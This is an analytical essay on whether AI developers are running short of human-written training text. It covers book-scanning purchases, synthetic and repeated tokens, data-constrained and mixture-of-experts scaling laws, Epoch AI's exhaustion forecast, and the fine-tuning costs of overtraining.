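In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue argues that AI companies used to have effectively unlimited internet text and too few chips, but are now entering a "data-limited regime". He calls for an effort to collect data that is as ambitious as the effort to build data centres. He puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Some of this money pays experts to write difficult tasks for reinforcement learning, so the total is weak evidence about the supply of ordinary text. Much of the data Depue wants, such as undocumented procedures inside companies, was never on the web.

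The research organisation Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity (more text of the same kind), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (skills and knowledge missing altogether). In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it judges that limited quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs. It also thinks that more good internet text would have made progress in 2025 faster, although new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. These are judgements rather than measurements, but the essay argues that data will not stop AI progress, so its author had no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage.

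In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), IFP doubts that "peak data" fully describes the problem, which it treats as one of access. This is compatible with a shortage of good public text, since data doesn't help developers who can't get it.

Purchases are better evidence than statements, because they show what companies will pay for. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Project Panama, which the Washington Post described on 27 January 2026 from unsealed court documents, according to SmarterArticles' *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026). Literary Hub recounts that Anthropic bought millions of books from used-book retailers, cut them apart with a hydraulic machine and scanned the pages. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* puts the cost at tens of millions of dollars in about a year, and cites a supplier's proposal to scan between 500,000 and 2 million books in about six months.

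Two million books add little to the size of a training set. If each has about 100,000 tokens, together they have 0.2 trillion, a little over 1% of Llama 3's training data. Buying them makes sense only if their text is much better than web text or covers things the web does not.

The price also suggests that good text was already short. At around $10 a book, the text costs about $100 per million tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on a million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That costs less than a dollar if a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A company that pays a hundred times as much for text as for the compute to train on it wants more of that kind of text than it has, even if it can spread the cost over several models.

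Anthropic also had a legal reason to buy books. TMTPost reports that the company had earlier downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that the downloads infringed copyright but that scanning purchased books for training was fair use. Some purchases may therefore have replaced text Anthropic already had.

Evidence about other buyers is more uneven:

- In 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, reporters hid a tracking device in a book order and followed it to an Amazon site in Las Vegas that scans and destroys books for AI training.
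- A Dutch antiquarian bookseller told Fortune (2026) that he took a request for about 3,000 titles for spam. SmarterArticles adds that most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, and that the request came from 2077AI, which describes itself as a non-profit foundation for open data.
- Booksellers in several countries report mass orders for obscure titles, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026). They suspect AI companies, but often do not know who the buyers are.
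- The book-database company ISBNdb advertised bulk purchases for AI training. After 404 Media reported this, the company withdrew the offer, called it a test of market interest and denied ever having bought, scanned or sold a book for the purpose.

Text in some languages is scarcer still. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English. At that share, the 510 trillion tokens in Google's index would include under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. Much Chinese writing is also on platforms such as WeChat that do not share it with outside developers. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build national training datasets by 2028.

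Chinese developers can still assemble very large datasets because they also train on other languages. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. In Forethought's terms, these developers lack coverage of Chinese more than they lack quantity of text.

### Unique, repeated and machine-written tokens

A token count can be split into three parts. Let U be the number of unique tokens written by people, p the average number of passes over them, and S the number of machine-written tokens. Then

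D = pU + S

and the number of unique human tokens per parameter is (D − S)/(pN). Few developers disclose both p and S, but one of them is enough to set an upper limit on U. The table does this for five models, using Tramel's figures and counting active parameters. A dash means that the figure is not available.

| Model | Training tokens | Machine-written | Passes | Unique human tokens, at most | Tokens per active parameter | Unique human tokens per active parameter, at most |
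|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | none | – | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 trillion | – | 1.5 | 4 trillion | 188 | 125 |
| Phi-4 | 10 trillion | 5.5 trillion | – | 4.5 trillion | 714 | 321 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | about 8 trillion | – | 9 trillion | 1,308 | 692 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 25 trillion | at least 2.1 trillion | – | 22.9 trillion | 7,143 | 6,543 |

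Arcee's Trinity Large has a slightly larger dataset than Llama 3.1 405B but at least 40% less human text. Its synthetic part consists of 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion in various languages and 0.8 trillion of code. For Phi-4, Microsoft took 40% of the tokens from synthetic data, 15% from rewritten web pages and only 15% from filtered web text. The rest came from code and acquired sources.

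For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia added more than 3 trillion unique tokens to the previous generation's already large dataset. It produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by using a language model to reword medium- to high-quality web pages in five different ways, so rewrites could account for up to 70% of the addition.

The most extreme case is Baguettotron, a 321-million-parameter model from the company Pleias. Its 200 billion training tokens, or 623 per parameter, are all synthetic and were generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. If those articles average 10,000 tokens, they contain 500 million tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. The models that generated the synthetic text had learned from much more human text.

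These figures support the claim that token counts overstate the use of new human text, but the known corrections are too small to account for overtraining. Phi-4's ratio could still be up to 16 times Chinchilla's when only its human text is counted. The use of machine-written text does not prove a shortage of human text, because a developer may prefer machine-written text for its clearer explanations or more useful format. However, Forethought notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text.

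When a dataset's size is compared with Epoch AI's effective stock of public human text, it should include repeated tokens, because the stock already allows for repeated passes, but exclude machine-written ones. Of Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens, at most about 9 trillion count towards exhausting that stock.

### How useful repeats are

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the study behind Epoch AI's allowance for repeats, replaced the token count in the Chinchilla law with an effective one:

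D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. If R* is 15, four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 passes over new text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16.

In this formula, an extra pass over the data can be useless but never harmful, whereas real models eventually overfit. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team excluded most of the overfitted runs when it fitted the formula.

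Kim and colleagues asked how good a model can get if text is limited but compute is not. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, adding more passes over the text or more parameters eventually made the results worse, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. They then increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss approached a limit of 3.43 as they grew.

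The team did better still with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Combining ensembles with larger models gave a limit that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match. If that held at the scale of Llama 3, which is a very long extrapolation, 15 trillion tokens would be as useful as almost 80 trillion are with the usual method.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one, which defeats the main purpose of overtraining. But Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight into a single 300-million-parameter model that kept 83% of the improvement. A developer could therefore get most of the gain by using the extra compute once, in training.

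### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm from repetition directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-pass runs and used it to predict the others as if every repeat were new text. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap grew with the number of passes and the size of the model. The simplest version of their law adds one term for this gap:

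L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Repeats still reduce the text penalty, but each one adds to an overfitting penalty whose size depends on the fitted constant P. In a more detailed version with four fitted constants, the harm from each extra pass also increases.

The team tested that version by training models chosen using three scaling laws. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the loss, so lower is better.

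| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | 2023 repetition law | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ operations | 25.31 (280 million parameters, 12 passes) | 23.91 (500 million, 7 passes) | 22.90 (700 million, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 10¹⁹ operations | 18.95 (390 million, 8 passes) | 18.65 (550 million, 6 passes) | 18.48 (700 million, 5 passes) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ operations | 20.44 (700 million, 10 passes) | 19.34 (950 million, 7 passes) | 17.73 (2.2 billion, 3 passes) |

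With 500 million tokens, doubling the compute made the results worse under both older laws but better under the new one, because the extra compute went into a larger model with fewer passes over the text. A developer short of text should therefore move away from overtraining, at least if it ignores the cost of inference.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got more from the same text by adding a second training task, in which the model predicts the next token after random gaps appear in the text. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, mostly on 100 million unique tokens, with strong weight decay already in use. The reduction in loss from the added task grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to about 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that the task has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, although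 each training step takes more compute.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that the loss from Lovelace and colleagues' recipe on 100 million tokens fell to 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and then rose, partly because the recipe used the same settings for models of every size. They trained models with 30 million to 398 million parameters for 2 to 64 passes, and worked out how weight decay and the learning rate should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of passes. With these adjustments and ensembles, they reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and less than 3.20 at 10²⁰. Perplexity at 10²⁰ operations was 14% lower than the earlier recipe's best.

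Together these studies suggest that compute can replace some missing text, but their scale is very small. The largest dataset has 6 billion unique tokens, 2,500 times fewer than the number of tokens Llama 3 was trained on.

### Repetition in overtrained models

The overfitting penalty depends on N/U, the number of parameters per unique token, so it should be smallest for heavily overtrained models. In the first test above, the best model had 700 million parameters and 250 million unique tokens. Llama 3 8B had up to 1,875 unique tokens per parameter, so under the simple version of the law, each extra pass would add a penalty about 5,000 times smaller than in that test. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, the gain from a second pass would also be smaller, but only by a factor of about 56. If so, a developer could match Llama 3 8B's ratio of training tokens to parameters with four passes over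 3.75 trillion unique tokens and lose little.

Jha and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained models with 80 million active parameters at 20 and at 80 tokens per active parameter. For the same number of passes, the simple law predicts that repetition does a quarter as much damage at the higher ratio, but the damage was about the same at both. They did not test ratios in the hundreds or thousands, so how well heavily overtrained models tolerate repetition remains uncertain.

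Their main finding is that mixture-of-experts models get worse sooner than dense models when training text is repeated. The team compared the two types at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, with up to 8.5 billion parameters in total. It kept the number of training tokens fixed and varied how many were unique. The dense models got slightly worse at eight passes, while the mixture-of-experts models were already noticeably worse at four. The mixture-of-experts models were better than the dense ones when the text was unique, but worse by 32 passes.

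The damage from repeating text tracked total parameters rather than active ones. This matters because most current flagship models are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has 673 training tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter, so its developer probably had much less room to repeat text than if only active parameters counted. With strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even beyond 64 passes. No method fully matched the results from unique text.

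### Repeating good text by choice

A developer that repeats text may still have new text available but prefer to repeat a better selection. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 in 2020. Jha and colleagues note that the company made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but less than one over its Common Crawl data. Web text was plentiful for a model trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Because the DCLM filter shrinks the raw pool by more than 40 times, Jha and colleagues also compared 32 passes over filtered text with a single pass over unfiltered text. The single pass gave better results. But when they held the number of passes fixed, a larger share of filtered text always helped, and they think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both extremes. Their experiment supports repeating filtered text a few times, but not dozens of times.

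A developer that chooses to repeat good text would still usually prefer new text of the same quality, so good text is almost always scarce in that sense. A more useful measure is how much the developer loses by repeating it. The loss is small for up to about four passes over the whole dataset. OLMo 2 32B and LLaMA-65B, the few models with known figures for whole datasets, were trained for well under four passes. Neither figure suggests a severe shortage. Anthropic's willingness to pay about $100 per million tokens for books is stronger evidence that good text was scarce.

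## Whether the largest models moved the date

Epoch AI's exhaustion date depends only on the largest training dataset, so Meta did not bring it closer by training Llama 3 8B on the corpus it had assembled for its flagship. The date moves only if a flagship takes more text than the forecast assumes for its compute, and the size of the move is

shift in years = log₁₀(text used / text forecast) / 0.38

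where 0.38 is the yearly growth of training datasets in orders of magnitude. Two flagships with disclosed figures, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, give quite different results.

### Meta's own scaling study

Meta sized its flagship with the fixed-budget method from the Chinchilla study. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. It then fitted a power law to the best model at each budget, giving the best number of tokens for a compute budget C:

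D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Meta's law, extended to the flagship's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, gives an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Meta therefore did not overtrain the flagship by its own law. It used 6% less text than the optimum, which would delay exhaustion by less than a month.

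The 20-to-1 rule gives 11.3 trillion tokens for the same compute. Meta used 1.39 times as many, which brings the date forward by four and a half months.

Meta's optimum is probably too high. Its largest experiments used 3,800 times less compute than the flagship, so a tiny change in the fitted exponent greatly changes the extrapolated optimum. The published constants, rounded to two decimals, give only 10.5 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter. Meta's figure of 16.55 trillion requires an exponent of about 0.538. Czech and colleagues estimate that Meta's method overstates the optimal amount of text by about 60%. Correcting for that also gives roughly 10 trillion tokens, as does the refitted Chinchilla law. Meta may therefore have unintentionally overtrained its flagship by a factor of about two.

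That would have cost it little, since Meta found that the curves flatten around their lowest point as compute grows.

If Meta's law is right, the data would run out sooner even if no developer overtrained. The law's exponent is 0.538, and any exponent above 0.5 means that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. A compute-optimal run would therefore need 400 trillion tokens at about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, instead of 4.8 × 10²⁸ under the 20-to-1 rule. If compute grows 5.8-fold a year, the rate that matches the historical growth in datasets, exhaustion comes about eight months sooner. But this estimate extends the law to more than a million times the compute of Meta's largest experiments.

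### DeepSeek-V4 Pro

DeepSeek's flagship looks much more overtrained. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would train a dense model with 284 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly projected 280 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion tokens for about 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek used 5.8 times as much text as the 20-to-1 rule prescribes, a shift of two years. Under the forecast, a 33-trillion-token dataset would not appear until some developer had 34 times DeepSeek's compute.

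The shift is relative to a compute-optimal developer with DeepSeek's compute budget, which was only about a quarter of what Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B. If the largest dataset had grown 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, it would have reached 33 trillion by early 2025 and about 86 trillion by the time V4 Pro came out. Heavy overtraining made up for some of DeepSeek's lack of compute, but its dataset was still about a year behind that trend.

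If we count all 1.6 trillion parameters, V4 Pro has 21 tokens per parameter, and the shift in DeepSeek's date shrinks from two years to about a week.

Active parameters are the right count for calculating how much text a given amount of compute can process. In DeepSeek's model, each token passes through only 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters. If each token had passed through all of them, the run would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 33 times what DeepSeek used. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also recommends comparing models on active parameters, because these largely determine the compute for both training and inference.

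The 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models, but V4 Pro is sparse. Applying the rule to its total parameters assumes that the best ratio for a model this sparse is about 650 tokens per active parameter, while applying it to active parameters assumes that the best ratio is 20 however sparse the model is. Both assumptions can be checked against scaling laws for mixture-of-experts models.

### The best ratio for mixture-of-experts models

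Sparsity is the share of a model's parameters that stay inactive for each token, about 97% for V4 Pro. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) varied sparsity and model size at several fixed compute budgets. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. They attribute this to inactive parameters adding capacity with almost no extra compute, while the smaller active part leaves compute for more tokens. The best number of tokens per active parameter therefore rises with sparsity. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) likewise found that, at any budget, the best mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token and trains on more text than the best dense model.

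How far the ratio rises depends on the budget. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to more than 280 training runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. Their models have from 1 expert (a dense model) to 32, and each token uses one. The ratios below follow from the best configurations they list.

| Training operations | Tokens per parameter, dense | Tokens per active parameter, 32 experts | Rise in ratio | Rise in text |
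|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 37 | 6.5 times | 2.6 times |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 20 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 11 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

Their best ratio for dense models is about 5, far below Chinchilla's 20, so the relative changes are more useful than the absolute levels. The rise shrinks by about 40% with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the rise would disappear before 10²⁴ operations, well below V4 Pro's compute budget.

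Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a law to much sparser models at Amazon, with up to 79 billion parameters in total, and found the same trends as Abnar and colleagues at five compute budgets. For experts a quarter of the usual width and a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ operations, the best ratio calculated from their published coefficients rises from about 63 tokens per active parameter at 50% sparsity to about 320 at 97%, so a ratio of 650 doesn't seem absurd.

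But in this law too, the best ratio falls as compute grows, and is only about 26 at V4 Pro's budget and sparsity. That figure is uncertain because the data do not determine the exponent for model size precisely, and the largest model used to fit the law had 2.7 billion active parameters.

A third law gives a middling answer. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) sets the length of its training runs with a law by Tian and colleagues:

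D = 5.2232 × C^0.4905

For V4 Pro's compute, this gives 9.4 trillion tokens, or about 55 per active parameter. The table shows how far DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens shift the date under each optimum. The fourth row multiplies the Chinchilla ratio by 6.5, the largest increase that Ludziejewski and colleagues found.

| Assumed optimum | Tokens per active parameter | Best amount of text | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
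| 20 per active parameter | 20 | 5.7 trillion | 24 months |
| Sarkar and colleagues, extrapolated | 26 | 6.5 trillion | 22 months |
| Tian and colleagues | 55 | 9.4 trillion | 17 months |
| 6.5 times the Chinchilla ratio | 130 | 14.5 trillion | 11 months |
| 20 per total parameter | 653 | 32.5 trillion | 1 week |

A shift of one to two years seems most likely. None of these laws puts the optimum near 650 tokens per active parameter at DeepSeek's compute. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* similarly concludes that recent open flagships in general have much higher ratios than training efficiency would suggest, even allowing for sparsity, and it attributes the excess to the cost of running the models.

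Total parameters still affect how well a model uses its text. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that adding parameters kept improving results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but that reasoning got worse once a model had too many parameters for its training text. Reasoning therefore has an optimal ratio of tokens to total parameters. This gives a developer that wants a very large sparse model to reason well a reason to train on more text, apart from inference costs, and it may explain some of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens.

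Sparsity is also still rising. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that developers of large mixture-of-experts models have been increasing total parameters faster than active ones. In DeepSeek's models, the share of parameters that are active fell from 5.5% in V3 to 3.1% in V4 Pro. If sparser models do have higher optimal ratios of tokens to parameters at large scale, a forecast based on 20 tokens per parameter will increasingly underestimate how much text even a compute-optimal flagship needs.

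Hardware limits how sparse a model can usefully be. Sarkar and colleagues found that the sparsest model they considered was always best when judged on compute alone. But sparser models use chips less efficiently. With four servers for five days, the team could not have completed the recommended run at any sparsity above 96%, and a less sparse model would have reached a lower loss in that time.

### Why the stock did not run out in 2025

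Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens by 2025 if they overtrained their largest models by a factor of 100. The largest dataset any developer has disclosed is the 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, some of them images, which is about 13% of that stock. The next largest is Alibaba's 36 trillion for Qwen3.

The scenario required a single run with both an extreme overtraining ratio and an enormous compute budget. In the team's appendix, the overtraining factor reaches 100 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta overtrained Scout by a factor of 118, but the model has only 17 billion active parameters, so the run took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth as much. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model by compute, had a factor of 1.9. Using 300 trillion tokens at a factor of 100 would have required a model with 150 billion active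 parameters and 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations of training.

Few companies had that much compute to spare. *Where have the really big AI models gone*, published by Transformer, reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT model had used far more than the one before. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Training models to reason could improve them with less compute. Josh You did not expect a pre-training run of that size until 2027.

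Some people thought xAI had already completed one, but other estimates put its largest run closer to 10²⁶ operations. At that budget, even overtraining by a factor of 100 would have required about 180 trillion tokens, well short of the stock.

The factor also had weak support, since it came from assumed demand exponents and the published equations give a value below 10. The failure of the 2025 date is therefore weak evidence about the main forecast of 2028, which assumes no overtraining.

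### How a shortage limits overtraining

Suppose a developer training its flagship at V4 Pro's ratio can find no more text. It can keep the same 33 trillion tokens and increase the number of active parameters. When the ratio reaches 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 34 times as many active parameters and takes 34 times as much compute to train. If its compute grew 5.8-fold a year, the developer would need two years to acquire that much, exactly as long as the shift that overtraining caused.

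This holds for any overtraining factor k, because a developer that runs out of text with 1/k of the compute can then increase compute by a factor of k before its model becomes undertrained. Heavy overtraining changes when the largest dataset equals the stock, but not the maximum compute that compute-optimal training can use on that stock.

Growing the model further is called undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that its gains are at most equivalent to about 100 times more compute-optimal scaling. Under the refitted law, those gains diminish quickly. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, the optimal dense model has about 22 trillion parameters. The table starts from that model and uses all additional compute to add parameters. Its last column gives the increase in compute that would bring the same improvement if text were unlimited.

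| Training compute | Parameters | Equivalent compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 220 trillion | 6 times |
| 100 times | 2,200 trillion | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 22,000 trillion | 34 times |
| No limit | No limit | 56 times |

The first tenfold increase keeps most of its value, but the next tenfold increase adds only about another factor of three. The ceiling of 56 is somewhat below the team's rounded figure.

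A dense model 34 times larger also costs about 34 times as much per token to run. A developer would probably try repeated, machine-written or purchased text first, and lower its ratio of training tokens to parameters only to the extent that customers would cover the higher running cost.

As a compromise, a developer can use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds inactive parameters with little effect on the compute needed for each token. Kimi K2, at 16 tokens per total parameter, is already below the Chinchilla ratio of 20 by that count. But Jha and colleagues found that repeated text harms sparse models more, so this approach works less well for a developer that also makes many passes over its data.

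### What closed developers leave unknown

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably train some of the largest models, but without the token counts, outsiders can't tell whether those models moved the date. Estimates of compute are not enough, because the same compute can be used to train on very different amounts of text. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra assumes the Chinchilla ratio. If the developers had used 10 times that ratio with the same compute, the figure would be about 41 trillion.

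Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any model before it, but gives no number. The article also describes compute as an amount of data processing, so it may mean that Grok 4 used the most compute.

The unknown figures could change the forecast in either direction. On the historical trend, the largest dataset should have reached about 150 trillion tokens by December 2026. If a closed developer has trained on that much public text, the forecast of exhaustion in early 2028 still holds. If the largest dataset is still about 40 trillion tokens and growth resumes at 2.4 times a year, the forecast moves to mid-2029.

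The ratio would matter most in a run of 10²⁷ operations. Such a run would need 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and about 335 trillion at V4 Pro's 673 tokens per active parameter. The larger figure exceeds Epoch AI's central estimate of the entire stock in 2024.

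## Whether extra tokens keep helping at very high ratios

If models stop improving beyond some number of tokens per parameter, developers have no reason to go further, which limits how much sooner overtraining can exhaust the supply of text. For a given training budget, the amount of text used rises with the square root of the ratio. With a ceiling of 1,000 tokens per parameter, a developer would use at most 7 times the Chinchilla amount of text, and the supply would run out at most 2.2 years sooner. With a ceiling of 10,000, the limits are 22 times and 3.6 years.

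In experiments so far, loss keeps falling at very high ratios. But some researchers have found that long training makes small models harder to fine-tune or compress, which could give developers a reason to stop earlier.

### Training on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

Under the Chinchilla law, the text penalty always shrinks with more tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter in a single pass over web text and code. At the highest ratios, loss was still falling and average accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks was still rising.

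Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter, which took 1.5 trillion tokens. The team lacked the compute to train larger models beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and stopped at 500 for the 2.5-billion-parameter model. For models above 150 million parameters, the evidence therefore ends at about half of Llama 3 8B's ratio of 1,875.

Sardana and colleagues saw no support for de Vries's critical model size, the practical limit on how far a model can shrink without losing quality. But loss can keep falling with more tokens even if there is a limit on model size. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, for example, loss falls indefinitely, yet there is a hard limit at about 15% of the optimal size.

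Progress at high ratios also seems fairly predictable. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640. They assumed that the exponents α and β are equal, and rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of compute and the ratio M:

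L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η), where η = α/2

The ratio changes the expression in brackets but not the exponent on C. A heavily overtrained model therefore has a higher loss for its compute, but ten times the compute still cuts its avoidable loss by the same percentage as it would at a lower ratio, as long as the developer enlarges the model in proportion to the training text. Sardana and colleagues found nearly the same pattern between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter.

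Gadre and colleagues then fitted their law to five small models and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was accurate, although the larger run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones combined. But one of the five already had 320 tokens per parameter, so the test only doubled the ratio. It is stronger evidence that the law can predict larger runs than that it can predict more extreme ratios.

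### The value of a second 15 trillion tokens

Training a model of fixed size on more and more text brings smaller and smaller gains. The table shows this for a model with 8 billion parameters, using the scaling law refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues.

| Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Text penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 20 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 2.157 |
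| 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |
| 30 trillion | 3,750 | 0.173 | 0.025 | 2.015 |

Increasing the training data from 160 billion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.135. Another 15 trillion tokens lowers it by only 0.007. Beyond that, unlimited text could lower it by at most another 0.025.

Making the model 13% larger instead would bring the same improvement with 8.1 × 10²³ training operations rather than 1.44 × 10²⁴, but each inference token would take 13% more compute. The smaller model uses less compute overall only if it processes more than about 310 trillion inference tokens. Google's models process that many for outside software in about a week, though the traffic is spread over many models.

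Sardana and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs several times, each time including higher ratios, so their fits help show how far the law can be trusted in this range. The next table uses their constants to estimate the effect of a second 15 trillion tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model. The figures are approximate because the published exponents have only two decimals.

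| Runs included in the fit | Reduction in loss | Equivalent increase in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.043 | 61% |
| Up to 250 | 0.032 | 41% |
| Up to 500 | 0.029 | 30% |
| All runs, up to 10,000 | 0.015 | 16% |

A scaling law fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios predicts about three times as much gain as one fitted to all the runs. Sardana and colleagues conclude that models keep learning at extreme ratios, but more slowly than laws fitted at ordinary ratios predict.

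The worked example is probably not far too generous, even though the refitted Chinchilla law also comes from runs at ordinary ratios. The law's text penalty falls more steeply, so little of it is left by 15 trillion tokens, and its estimate of 13% is close to the 16% from the full set of runs. A larger worry is that none of the team's curves fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, so the formula itself may be too simple for ratios in the thousands.

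### Fine-tuning after long training

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, for example to follow instructions, so a lower pre-training loss is worth little if the improvement disappears during fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this happened.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" compared checkpoints from the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning each on the same instruction data at its best learning rate. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. Afterwards, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on the ARC science questions. Overall, it only matched the checkpoint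 trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its training text brought no benefit that lasted through fine-tuning. The decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter.

The effect varied with the task. When the team fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on those questions kept improving with more pre-training. But the later checkpoints lost more of their other abilities, and after fine-tuning they scored lower than earlier ones on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

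Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that the longer a model trains, the more a change of a given size to its parameters damages what it has learned. To test this, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text. The benefit of extra text outweighs the added sensitivity at first, but the sensitivity later grows faster, and the altered model gets worse as pre-training continues. This decline starts earlier when the changes are larger.

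Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage because it changes the parameters less, but the model may learn the new task less well. On several tasks, even the best learning rate did not prevent an eventual decline.

The team saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, which it tested up to 3 trillion tokens. This is only partly reassuring, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the ratio at which the decline began in OLMo-1B.

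### More text or a lower learning rate

Later work supports this observation but casts doubt on the explanation for it. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also found that longer pre-training can make OLMo checkpoints less stable when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that later checkpoints forget more when fine-tuned with a high learning rate. They attribute this mainly to how developers lower the learning rate during pre-training.

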